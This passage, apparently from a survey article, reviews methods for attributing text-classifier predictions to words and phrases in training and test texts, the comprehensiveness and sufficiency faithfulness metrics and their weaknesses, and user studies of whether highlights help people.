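| Similarity with token gradients | 84.0% | 71.6% |
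| Similarity with integrated gradients | 53.0% | 80.9% |
| Similarity with word classifier | 99.0% | – |

The best variant overall found the rating in 99.0% of reviews, compared with 98.0% for the best variant with influence functions and 78.0% for integrated gradients on the review itself. But the best variant overall used neither influence functions nor scores for the tokens of individual training texts. Its success shows that reviews similar to one with a rating also tend to contain ratings.

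The combinations vary so much that a developer looking for an unknown artifact wouldn't know which to use. Whole-example influence also scored zero partly because of how it was tested. The test counted every token equally, which probably filled the list with common words, whereas a person reading the retrieved reviews might have noticed the ratings.

On HANS, similarity worked much better than influence, which barely improved on counting all tokens equally. Even the 80.9% result shows only that the mark fell on a shared word. A reader would still have to notice that the marked words were shared.

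### New artifacts in tweets and questions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then looked for artifacts that nobody had reported. They noticed nothing unusual when they read whole tweets that influenced their toxic-tweet classifier. When they counted the top training tokens for misclassified tweets, they found "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking "white" in test tweets flipped 33.3% of predictions, and masking the others flipped between 5.0% and 13.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token.

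Highlighting the test tweets worked about as well. It identified the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". Masking any one of these flipped between 7.1% and 13.6% of predictions. So the training tweets added some suspect tokens, but they weren't needed to discover that the classifier relied on punctuation.

"White" and "trash" probably came from the insult "white trash", which is legitimate evidence that a tweet is toxic. Listing the words separately makes them look like two unrelated artifacts.

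The other discovery was about BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. For the question "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training example was a question about whether one kind of basil was the same as another. To check whether the classifier relied on this wording, the researchers reworded every test question of the form "Is X the same as Y?". When they changed it to "Is X and Y the same?", which has the same correct answer, 10% of the classifier's answers flipped. When they changed it to "Is X different from Y?", which reverses the correct answer, only 23% flipped.

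The word "same" hints at this problem, but the pattern is the form of the whole question. Pezeshkpour and colleagues first noticed this pattern by reading the influential examples, and they list whole-example influence as sufficient to find it.

### The need for the right test texts

All these searches need test texts that expose the artifact. The 100 film reviews all contained ratings, and HANS was designed to expose reliance on overlap. For a nine-person user study, the researchers planted the artifacts themselves. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this dependence their biggest caveat and suggest that people could build challenging test sets interactively. Han and colleagues had earlier used influence functions to study artifacts, but they too started from ones they already suspected.

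A simple statistic for how strongly each word is associated with a label needs no test texts. On the film reviews, one of its top five words was a number, which could have been enough to alert a developer. But the statistic can't show whether the classifier uses the number, and it can't find a pattern such as the form of a question.

### From a test word to a training word

Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, had already linked single words in the test text to single words in training examples. They use gradients to find the test word that most affects the prediction. They then use influence functions to estimate how each training example affects that word's gradient score. To find the responsible training word, they replace each word in the example with an unknown-word symbol and measure how much the estimate changes. This method is close to IF++, but with single words instead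 of phrases.

One test sentence begins "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" and then recommends low expectations. The classifier labelled it positive because of "best". The training texts that influenced this prediction included "another best of the year selection", where "best" is praise. Comparing the two uses of "best" makes the mistake easy to understand, but only if the reader also sees the surrounding words.

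Meng and colleagues tested the scores by replacing influential training words with synonyms chosen to make the classifier's correct predictions wrong. Changing one training review for each test review cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 93.2% to 68.1%. IMDB has 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, so the changes could have affected a large part of the training set, which makes the drop less striking. A comparison with random synonym replacements would show how much the choice of words mattered.

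### Words or phrases?

The restaurant review and the birthday review from the opening example show what TracIn-WE can miss. Apart from the added aspect word "service", they share only "the", some punctuation, and the start and end tokens. TracIn-WE therefore gives "forgot" and "starters" a score of exactly zero. TracIn+ can give "forgot the starters" a high score because it uses gradients from layers where different words share parameters.

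Negation causes a different problem. Suppose a training review with a positive label says that a meal was "worth the wait". The word "worth" could get a large negative score for the new review, correctly showing that the training review pushes the classifier away from the label *negative*. But highlighting only "worth" doesn't show the reader that the reviews differ because the new one says "not".

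One can keep the exact sum and drop the need for shared words by using deeper layers. *dattri-LLM* relies on the fact that a linear layer applies the same weights at every position in a text. The product of two texts' gradients is then a sum over all pairs of positions:

$$\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z') = \sum_t\sum_s (a_t\cdot a'_s)(g_t\cdot g'_s)$$

Here $a_t$ is the layer's input at position $t$ of the training text, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The primed symbols are the same quantities at position $s$ of the test text. Adding up the terms that link "forgot the starters" to "not worth the wait" would give that pair's exact share of the layer's score. Like other token shares, this share does not measure the effect of deleting the words.

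Word-level influence is easier to define when a model makes a prediction for every word. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022) covers classifiers that label each token, for example as part of a name, and uses token-level influence to find wrong labels. Language models learn to predict each training token. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores training tokens by how much their probabilities differ between two updated versions of the model. Adjacent high-scoring tokens can form phrases, such as "centered on the city of Rome".

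A text classifier predicts one label for the whole text, so the words in its training texts are only inputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) calls the influence of an input token "a little ambiguous" and defines it as the effect of slightly scaling the token's embedding. Masking the token or taking its share of a sum are equally reasonable definitions, and they can rank the words of the same training text differently.

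## How can one tell whether a highlighted span is what the classifier used?

Researchers test a highlight by changing the text and seeing how the classifier's output changes, because there is no reference list of the words a neural network relied on. The two standard measures take little computation, but the altered texts are unlike any the classifier was trained on. A highlight can also score well and still make no sense to an expert.

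### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues define both measures by the probability of the label that the classifier chose:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability of the predicted label $j$ for the full text $x$. The other two terms are its probability for the text without the highlight $r$ and for the highlight alone. A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the highlight is sufficient.

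Suppose the classifier gives the restaurant review a 92% probability of being negative about the service. The other probabilities below are also invented.

| Highlight | Negative, without the highlight | Negative, with only the highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not worth the wait" | 40% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| "The food was good" | 96% | 3% | −0.04 | 0.89 |

Removing the praise makes the classifier slightly more confident, so the comprehensiveness score is negative.

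Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different faults in a highlight. In a review with several complaints, highlighting only one may be sufficient but not comprehensive. Highlighting the entire review would score well on both measures without explaining anything, so a fair test has to control the length of the highlight.

DeYoung and colleagues either set the highlight's length to that of the average human highlight in the dataset, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. These tokens need not be adjacent, so the average tests a ranking of tokens rather than a phrase. To test phrases, one has to rank them and give every method the same number of tokens, as Sun and colleagues did when they compared tokens with span pairs.

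### Masked text is unfamiliar text

A classifier trained on complete reviews has never seen "The food was good, but the service was" followed by four blanks. If it treats blanks as a sign of a positive review, blanking out any four words will lower the probability of *negative*, and every highlight will look comprehensive. Comprehensiveness then measures the classifier's reaction to damaged text as well as the importance of the missing words. Sufficiency is even more prone to this problem because measuring it usually involves removing most of the text.

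One response is to damage the text less. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) erase random parts of each token's embedding instead of whole tokens. If a token has an importance score of 0.8, the soft version of the sufficiency test keeps each number in its embedding with a probability of 80%, and the soft comprehensiveness test keeps each with a probability of 20%. The soft tests therefore take the scores themselves into account, whereas the ordinary measures treat all highlighted tokens alike.

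To check the measures, Zhao and Aletras paired explanations from five attribution methods with random scores for the same texts. They counted how often the real explanation scored better on each measure. Averaged over four datasets, soft masking raised this share from 39.4% to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and from 34.9% to 46.2% for sufficiency.

That is an improvement, but random guessing would pick the real explanation half the time. Ties may account for some of the shortfall, since both measures set negative changes to zero and a tie doesn't count as a success. The check also assumes that the attribution methods are more faithful than random scores, which is part of what one wants to find out.

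Soft masking can introduce its own bias. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test. For example, suppose one method scores four tokens 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives them the squares of those scores. Both methods rank the tokens identically, but the test keeps an average of 2 tokens for the first and 1.22 for the second.

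Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. In the example, a power of one half makes the second method's scores equal to the first's. They repeat the test for shares from 0 to 1. On the language models Llama and Mistral, their attribution method did well on corrected comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on corrected sufficiency.

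They also run the test with the network's attention weights frozen at their values for the original text. This separates the effect of losing a word's content from the effect of the network shifting its attention when words are removed. The altered input is still unlike the training data, though, as it is when soft masking erases most of an embedding.

### Comparing one classifier with another

Averaging over lengths creates another problem when comparing classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with two models, each a weighted sum of four inputs that all equal 1, so the weights are perfect explanations. The comprehensiveness column gives the average fall in output as one removes the inputs one by one, starting with the most important.

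| Weights | Comprehensiveness of the perfect explanation | Range of possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50–0.75 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35–0.90 |

The second model gets a better score only because it depends mostly on one input. Interactions between words have a similar effect. If either of two words is enough for a label, removing just one changes nothing, so even the best possible order of removal scores poorly.

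Edin and colleagues found large differences in real classifiers too. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect or poor. They correct for this by rescaling:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{A - A_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $A$ is the original score, and the other two terms are the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could produce for that text and classifier. Both perfect explanations in the table then score 1.

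Trying every order is impossible for all but the shortest texts, since ten words have 3.6 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. It took about a minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for 512 tokens. For news topic classifiers, the search had to keep 1,000 orders instead of 5 before its results stabilized.

Rescaling often changed which classifier seemed to have the most faithful explanations, which casts doubt on the eleven published studies that Edin and colleagues found making such comparisons. It rarely changed which attribution method did best on a given classifier, so someone choosing a method for one classifier can probably skip rescaling. Rescaling also doesn't fix the masking problem, because the limits it uses come from masked texts too.

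### What a sufficiency score measured

A good sufficiency score seems to mean that a highlight carries strong evidence for the label. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested this on human highlights with four small networks (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo). Its six datasets covered argument detection, film sentiment, hate speech, natural language inference and two simpler tasks. In one of the simpler tasks, the classifier detects whether a sentence contains a given type of name, such as a person's, so the right highlight is the name itself.

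If low sufficiency scores mark strong evidence, a network should easily recognise highlights with low scores and should improve most when trained on them. Neither pattern appeared. How well a network recognised highlighted words was unrelated to sufficiency. Training a network's attention to follow the highlights improved its average results on 6 to 8 of 14 versions of the tasks, depending on the network. For BERT, lower sufficiency scores went with larger improvements (a correlation of −0.49), but with only six data points this could easily be chance.

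For individual texts, the results were often the opposite of the study's prediction. The networks usually did better on the 10% of texts with the highest scores, where the highlight alone was least adequate, than on the 10% with the lowest. On the tasks where training on highlights had helped most, the gap in accuracy was 62 percentage points for BERT and 75 for GPT-Neo, but 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

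The study concludes that sufficiency measures the effect of the surrounding text rather than the strength of the highlight, and proposes calling it *contextual impact*. In its example from a film review, the classifier gave "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive than the whole sentence. The other words therefore pulled the prediction down, but this doesn't show how useful the phrase is in general. Sufficiency also depends on the network. For the same highlights, it was positive for BERT across the tasks and mostly negative for ModernBERT.

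The link between the score and accuracy probably comes partly from how the score is calculated. The study used the probability of the correct label, not the predicted one. With two labels, a score of 0.6 is possible only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of at least 60% on the full text, which means it is right, while a score of −0.6 requires a probability of at most 40%, which means it is wrong. The case for renaming the measure doesn't depend on this link, because the formula compares a highlight with its context.

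### Agreement with people is a separate result

Comparing highlights with human marks avoids masking, but it measures whether the highlights match what people marked rather than whether the classifier used them. DeYoung and colleagues scored three attribution methods using both masking and human marks. The table reports agreement with people as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the tokens people marked rank near the top by attribution score.

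| Task and method | Match with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews: gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews: LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews: random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Inference: attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Inference: gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
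| Inference: LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Inference: random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention agreed best with people. LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness, but agreed with people hardly better than random scores did. On the inference task, LIME did best on every measure. A method can therefore do well on both agreement and faithfulness, but one can't infer either from the other.

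The random rows give a baseline for the other scores. Removing random tokens from film reviews lowered the label's probability by 0.058, nearly a third of the 0.187 drop from removing the tokens LIME selected. On inference, attention had a worse sufficiency score than random tokens.

### Legal experts and the European Court of Human Rights

Most human highlights in these datasets mark evidence any careful reader can recognise. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) chose a harder task, predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on a balanced set of 3,146 cases, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77.

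They extracted highlights with MaRC, the mask optimiser described earlier, and with ISR. For each case, ISR tries several attribution methods and highlight lengths and keeps the highlight whose removal changes the output most. They adapted ISR to select unbroken runs of at least five tokens.

The automatic scores divide each change in probability by the change caused by blanking out the whole text. If the review above had a 30% probability of being negative when blank, the maximum fall would be 0.62. "Not worth the wait" would then have a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.52/0.62, or 0.84. Normalised sufficiency is one minus the same ratio for sufficiency, which gives 0.89, so higher is better for both scores.

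| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 with only the highlights | F1 without the highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

MaRC is clearly best on the first two measures, and ISR is second on comprehensiveness. MaRC searches for masks that do well on almost exactly these two quantities, and ISR selects for the second of them, so their scores are better evidence that the searches worked than that the highlights are faithful. When Namazov and colleagues measured accuracy instead of confidence, attention did best with only the highlights, and LIME did best with the highlights removed.

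For the human test, a legal expert read the facts of ten cases in which the Court had found a violation and, knowing the outcome, marked the passages that supported it. Five cases concerned the right to a fair trial and five the right to private and family life. A second expert then saw only the text highlighted by MaRC, ISR or the first expert. For each set of highlights, she or he decided whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred.

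ISR's highlights failed both criteria in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's did in seven. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or pieces of a date and a paragraph number. Others stopped just before a key legal term. In a pilot with five different cases, a majority of the experts found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 highlights and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome at all.

Total length doesn't explain the difference. The first expert highlighted fewer tokens than MaRC (3,959 versus 5,183), but in fewer, longer passages (91 versus 168). The expert's passages kept the order of events, which matters when the complaint is about unfair or slow proceedings.

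The sample is small, and a single expert made the final judgments. That expert could probably also tell which highlights came from software, because in the published examples the software's text is all in lower case and contains symbols for unreadable characters, while the first expert's text is normal. These problems are unlikely to explain fragments like "stated that, based".

Namazov and colleagues also tried replacing the second expert with language models. Llama produced the best agreement, with a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the result gives little reason to trust the replacement.

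A third kind of test produced yet another ranking. *Remove and retrain* masks the highest-scoring tokens in the training and test texts, then trains a new classifier on what remains. The new classifier has learned from masked text, so that text is no longer unfamiliar. Attention did best, and ISR beat MaRC. However, the new classifier can learn to use words that the original one ignored. The test therefore shows which words carry information about the outcome, and these may not be the words the original classifier used.

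### When the annotators disagree

Even ordinary readers often mark different words. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Disagreeing Rationales*, using two collections of social media posts, one in English with three annotators per post and one in Portuguese with two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on which words to mark was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese.

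One English post insulted supporters of immigration. Two annotators marked words such as "illegal" and "islamic" and labelled the post hate speech. The third also marked "idiot" and labelled the post only offensive. Researchers usually keep the words that a majority marked, which would remove "idiot" here and lose the third annotator's reading.

Muscato and colleagues trained about ten versions of a classifier on each collection, using different ways of combining the annotators' marks. They scored each version with several measures and calculated how closely the measures agreed. "Hard" measures use a fixed set of highlighted words, and "soft" ones use graded scores.

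| Pair of measures | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Hard and soft comprehensiveness | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Hard and soft sufficiency | −0.46 | −0.21 |
| Overlap with human spans, and ranking of human-marked words | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ranking of human-marked words, and soft comprehensiveness | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Hard comprehensiveness and hard sufficiency | −0.52 | −0.74 |

The first two rows are the most worrying, because each compares two versions of the same measure, and the choice of version can reverse a ranking. When trained on majority marks in English, the attention-training method of Eilertsen and colleagues had a better hard sufficiency score than a rival method (−0.013 against 0.067) but a worse soft sufficiency score (0.283 against 0.145).

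The negative correlation in the last row means that versions which did well on one measure tended to do well on the other, because a low sufficiency score is good. Muscato and colleagues, however, describe it as a trade-off.

With only about ten versions, a correlation has to be stronger than roughly 0.63 in either direction to be distinguished from chance by the usual standard. The negative values for sufficiency therefore don't show that the two versions are negatively related, but they are a reason not to assume the versions are interchangeable.

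Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate 40 explanations on three scales, and agreement was low. For one sexist post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, ratings of how sensible the highlight was ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. On another scale, the raters judged whether the highlight reflected what had influenced the classifier. People can't see that from a highlight and a label, so these judgments are probably closer to a second rating of plausibility.

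### Is the explanation wrong, or the classifier?

When an expert rejects a highlight, the fault may lie with the classifier. If LEGAL-BERT had learned to associate certain dates or paragraph numbers with violations, a faithful method should highlight them, and a lawyer should find the result absurd. A method that always returned sensible legal passages would hide this problem. Namazov and colleagues themselves doubt how well the classifier captures the legal concepts.

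This reply is sound in principle, but the court study doesn't show that it applies. The fragments could equally come from a search that found odd combinations of tokens that affect the classifier only when the rest of the text is blank. The F1 scores are consistent with both explanations. Removing MaRC's highlights lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.44, while removing random ones lowered it to 0.54, so MaRC's highlights contained something the classifier needed. But MaRC's highlights alone gave an F1 of 0.58, not far above the 0.51 for random highlights.

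One could find out by editing the highlighted span. For example, if the classifier used highlighted dates, replacing them with other plausible dates should change some predictions. If no predictions change, the explanation is wrong. Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed the scores in film reviews, and a third of the predictions flipped. The edited reviews were still ordinary texts, so blanks unfamiliar to the classifier could not have caused the result.

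A close match between highlighted spans and the words people marked does not prove that the classifier used those words. The hate-speech classifier of Eilertsen and colleagues learned to reproduce human marks much more closely, yet removing the marked words affected it slightly less than before.

### What a sound test would combine

Sun argues that no single measure is enough for every task and use. The failures above suggest a combination:

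1. **Comparison with random spans.** Give every method the same number of tokens, arranged in spans of similar length, and include random spans. Report comprehensiveness and sufficiency together, at several lengths.
2. **More than one way of removing words.** Mask them, delete them and replace them with plausible alternatives. If the ranking of methods changes, it depends partly on how the classifier reacts to damaged text.
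3. **A measure that the method didn't optimise.** A method that searches for comprehensive highlights needs some other test as well.
4. **Edits that leave a normal text.** Change the highlighted words or the words around them, as in the test suggested earlier for the word "but", and check whether the label responds as the highlight predicts.
5. **A planted cause.** Train a classifier on data with a known artifact, confirm that it relies on the artifact, and check whether the method highlights it. This supplies the missing answer key, although real causes may be harder to find than planted ones.
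6. **Several human judges, reported separately.** Their disagreement sets a limit on how well any highlight can match them.

The order matters because the human judgments are hard to interpret without the other tests. If experts reject a highlight that passes the first five tests, the classifier probably uses bad evidence, and the highlight correctly shows this. If the highlight fails those tests, we can't learn anything about the classifier from the experts' opinion of it, even if they find it convincing.

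## Do highlights help people more than labels or whole examples do?

When people make a decision that a classifier could also make, seeing the predicted label helps them more than highlights do, and highlights help most when people also see the label. For finding faults in a classifier, highlights helped far more than whole training examples in the only direct comparison, which had nine participants.

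Highlights can help people in one way and hurt them in another. They often increase speed and trust without improving accuracy. Accuracy is the share of decisions people get right, and speed is how quickly they make them. Trust can mean how often people follow the classifier or how much they say they believe it. Satisfaction is how much they like the explanation.

### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, compared labels, highlights and examples on a single task. Participants read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the deceptive ones. Lai and Tan used 80% of the 1,600 reviews to train a linear classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. It classified 87% of the other 320 correctly.

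Each condition had 80 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and nobody took part in more than one. Participants practised on three reviews, saw the correct answers, and then judged 20 more. They earned a bonus for every correct answer.

One kind of highlight used a single colour to mark the ten words with the largest weights. Another, the heatmap, used darker shades of blue for larger weights. Neither showed whether a word pointed to *genuine* or *deceptive*, because that would have given away the label. Participants in the examples condition saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive review from the training data.

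| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier without people | 87.0% |

Without help, people did no better than chance. When no label was shown, both kinds of highlights improved accuracy by a small but statistically significant margin, while examples did not. The benefit of highlights may have come from the practice reviews. One of these was deceptive and had many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant reported looking for the same pattern in later reviews.

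The label alone raised people's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over working unaided. Adding the heatmap to the label raised accuracy another 10.6 points, and adding examples raised it 7.8. One sentence about the classifier's accuracy did slightly better than either explanation, with a gain of 12.7 points.

The examples also took time to read. Participants who saw examples without a label needed an average of 14.4 minutes for the whole session, the longest of any condition. Those who saw the label and the stated accuracy needed 8.3 minutes, the shortest.

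These results are only indirect evidence about spans. The highlights marked individual words, and Lai and Tan chose the examples for their similarity to the review, without estimating their influence on the classifier. No condition highlighted phrases inside the examples.

### Most of the gain came from following the label

Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of reviews for which participants gave the same answer as the classifier. Participants who saw the label and heatmap did so for 78.7% of reviews. When the classifier is much more accurate than people, following it more often improves their accuracy, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that participants understood the highlights.

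One can work out how well participants told good predictions from bad ones. Let $a$ be the share of correct predictions they followed and $b$ the share of wrong predictions they followed. Then

$$\text{trust} = 0.87a + 0.13b \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.87a + 0.13(1-b)$$

Participants with a heatmap followed 78.7% of the classifier's predictions and were right 72.5% of the time. These figures imply that they followed about 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, and Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two. If participants had chosen at random which 78.7% of predictions to follow, their accuracy would have been 71.2%, so their ability to spot the classifier's mistakes added only about one percentage point.

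In another condition, Lai and Tan highlighted ten random words instead of the ten most important ones. Participants still followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly more than those who saw only the label. The real heatmap produced more trust, so the choice of words mattered somewhat. But much of the effect came from the mere presence of highlights, which made the label look better supported than it was.

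Participants reacted similarly to accuracy figures. Lai and Tan told some of them that the classifier was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, but showed them the same predictions. These participants followed the classifier more often than people who saw no accuracy figure. When the statement added that the classifier was correct "5 out of 10 times", trust fell by about 10% and was no longer significantly different from trust in the label alone.

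Being easily persuaded helped participants here because the classifier was usually right. If the classifier had been right half the time, and participants had followed its correct and wrong predictions at the same rates as they did here, their accuracy would have been about 53%. The heatmap would then have increased their trust in the classifier without giving them much reason for it.

### How much could the explanations have told people?

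Participants may have gained little because the highlights contained little information, or because they couldn't use the information that was there. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the hotel study to separate these possibilities. They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how often each clue goes with each label. The best accuracy this decision-maker can reach with information $V$ is

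$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{s}\, P(s \mid v)\Big]$$

Here $v$ is what $V$ shows for one review, and $P(s \mid v)$ is the probability that the correct label is $s$ given that information. The ideal decision-maker always picks the more probable label, and the formula averages the resulting accuracy over all reviews.

An explanation can't improve this ideal accuracy for someone who already has the full text and the prediction, because software computes the explanation from them. Explanations can help real people only by making something in the text easier to notice or use. An ideal reader would already know what a frequent "my" implies about a hotel review, but most people need someone to point it out.

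To measure how much an explanation offers beyond what people already use, Guo and colleagues treat people's decisions without the explanation as information too. Let $H$ be those decisions, $Z$ the explanation and $X$ the full text. The share of the missing information that the explanation supplies by itself is

$$\frac{R_{H \cup Z} - R_H}{R_X - R_H}$$

One measure divides the improvement available from the explanation by the improvement available from using the text perfectly. In the hotel study, this share was between 26% and 39% for the heatmap and the examples. Both therefore contained clues that people had missed, but most of the useful information was in the rest of the review.

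The table shows how much each explanation actually raised accuracy over the label alone.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. By these estimates, random highlights produced about two-thirds of the heatmap's gain. A study without the random-highlight condition would have attributed the whole gain to the explanation.

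Guo and colleagues had to recreate the explanations because the published data did not include the ones participants saw. The recreated heatmaps and examples should be close to the originals, but the new random heatmaps mark different words. The researchers also grouped similar reviews to keep the ideal decision-maker from memorising the answers, so the estimated shares depend partly on the grouping.

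They applied the same method to an earlier study in which people judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews. That study tested four kinds of highlight, including some made by experts. Compared with showing only the classifier's prediction and confidence, the highlights changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. The highlights contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected.

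This makes sense because most people can recognise a complaint without help. Highlights could still help them find it faster or understand the classifier, but the accuracy of their decisions wouldn't reflect either benefit. Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first, to find out whether an explanation could add anything.

### Finding a planted fault

Developers looking for a fault in a classifier usually know the correct label already, so they need different information. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested three displays with nine graduate students who had experience with similar language models. One display showed whole training reviews chosen by an influence function, and another highlighted words in the review being classified. The third, training-feature attribution, highlighted words in influential training reviews.

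The researchers planted three kinds of artifact in a collection of film reviews:

- **Adjectives:** They inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive training reviews.
- **First names:** They replaced names in positive training reviews with one of six common first names.
- **Pronouns:** They made male pronouns a sign of positive reviews and female pronouns a sign of negative ones.

These patterns no longer predicted the label in the test reviews, so a classifier that relied on them made mistakes. Each student completed three tasks, each with a different display and a different kind of artifact. In each task, the student saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and had to name the artifacts and the label that went with them. Students could also enter their own texts to see how the classifier responded.

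| Display | Artifacts found | Matched to the right label | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training reviews | 3.7% | 100.0% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted test reviews | 31.6% | 100.0% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted training reviews | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Whole training reviews were almost useless. Students who saw them found an average of 3.7% of the artifacts, the same average as if eight students had found none and a ninth had found a third. Film reviews can be long, and the display didn't show that an ordinary adjective or a first name might matter. According to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, most students with this display gave up early, which also explains why they tried so few texts.

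Accuracy was highest with highlighted training reviews, but students spent about two minutes longer with them than with highlighted test reviews. Students may have kept going when they had promising words to check, so the extra time isn't necessarily a drawback. The study didn't measure trust or satisfaction.

The difference between whole reviews and either kind of highlight is large enough to take seriously, even with nine people. The difference between the two kinds of highlight is much less certain. It is about 1.4 completely solved tasks out of nine, and the researchers report no significance tests. They also assigned displays to artifacts at random, and with so few students, one display could have appeared with the easier artifacts more often.

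The planted artifacts also suited the method. They were all single words, which a highlight can mark exactly, and the students knew to look for words associated with a label. A pattern such as the form of a question would have been harder to highlight. However, the test reviews contained the planted words too, so the study could not test whether highlights in training examples reveal patterns missing from the classified text.

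### Good and bad highlights

Researchers can also test how people respond to good and bad highlights without involving a classifier. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, had online workers answer one of three questions about a text:

- Does this research abstract describe a study of older adults?
- Does this research abstract describe technology for online social interaction?
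- Is this Amazon review about a book?

Most of the highlights were excerpts, from single words to full sentences, that earlier workers had marked as reasons for their answers. Two researchers judged whether each one would help someone answer correctly. New workers then saw either texts without highlights or a set in which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts had useful highlights. They never saw a predicted label. The experiment collected 14,085 judgments from 1,337 workers.

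Useful highlights saved time but did not reliably improve accuracy. On the book question, they cut the median decision time from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds, while median accuracy stayed at 94%. They also saved time on the social technology question, where accuracy stayed at 67%. On the older adults question, median accuracy was 78% with useful highlights and 67% without any, but the difference was not significant. Workers were not significantly faster on this question either, perhaps because phrases such as "aged 60 and older" are easy to spot without help.

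Speed can be misleading, though. On the social technology question, workers took a median of 32.5 seconds without highlights and 18.5 seconds when every highlight was useless. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers who saw useless highlights learned to ignore them. But ignoring the highlights should have made them about as fast as workers without highlights, not much faster. They may have put in less effort, since they were significantly less accurate than workers who saw only useful highlights.

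Misleading highlights did the most damage when mixed with useful ones. The table shows F1 scores for the social technology question after combining several workers' answers for each abstract. "Misleading" highlights are those the researchers thought could lead a worker to the wrong answer.

| Abstracts with useful highlights | F1 where the highlight was misleading | F1 where the highlight was good |
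|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | – |
| 33% | 0.178 | 0.731 |
| 66% | 0.551 | 0.725 |
| 100% | – | 0.744 |

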